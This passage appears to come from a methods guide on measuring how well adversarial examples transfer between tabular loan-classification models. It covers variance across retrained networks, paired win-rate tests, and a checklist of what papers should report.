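The improvement that takes the least extra computing time is to attack fewer rows on each of more networks. Suppose the team has time to attack 5,000 rows per attack method, and the transfer rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across retrained networks. Five networks with 1,000 rows each give a standard error of about 4.5 points, while 25 networks with a different 200 rows each give about 2.1. Training the extra networks takes time, but the attack is often the slower step. A foundation model needs only a new context instead of retraining, though attacking it is slow. Retraining XGBoost as a target adds little time, because the team can test the same saved adversarial examples on every retrained model.

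Each new network should also differ in as many ways as possible. If all the sources share their training loans, their results will be correlated, and further runs soon stop helping. For k runs with variance V and average correlation ρ, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV.

If the standard deviation is 10 points and the correlation between runs is 0.3, the standard error of the mean is 6.6 points with five runs and 5.6 with fifty. With fifty independent runs, it would be 1.4.

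Hyperparameter search is the most reasonable step to run only once. In Bouthillier and colleagues' tests, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with a new search for each run and 21 hours when every run reused the settings from a single search. Reusing the settings was less reliable, but it did much better when everything else varied between runs than when only the starting weights did.

They also suggest counting how often one method beats the other across paired runs, and treating a win rate of at least 75 percent as a meaningful advantage. Detecting a 75 percent win rate takes 29 paired runs if the team accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 5 percent risk of a false negative. In the table above, A wins on three of five networks, or 60 percent. Detecting a true win rate of 60 percent with the same error risks would take 181 paired runs.

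A team with only one source model and one target model can still publish a useful result. It should report the paired test, name and release the two trained models, and limit its claim to those models.

### What a paper should report

Readers can compare one paper's transfer rates with another's only if both papers give:

- the attacker's data, her knowledge of the features and rules, and every query to the target, including any for labels or tuning
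- the version of the dataset, its columns after encoding, and how the researchers divided the rows among sources, targets, tuning and testing
- the scaling, the immutable features, the norm and budget, and the measured size of the changes after repair
- the rows in the denominator, the decision threshold, and the treatment of invalid rows and errors made before the attack
- each target's results on unaltered rows, random changes and a direct attack, and each attack's success on its source
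- the models and rows used to choose the settings, and the computing time given to each attack
- the number of trained sources, trained targets and attack seeds, and what changed between repetitions
- an interval for the main difference, the sources of variation it includes, and the number of comparisons made
- the outcome for every row and pair of models, with the code and the trained models.
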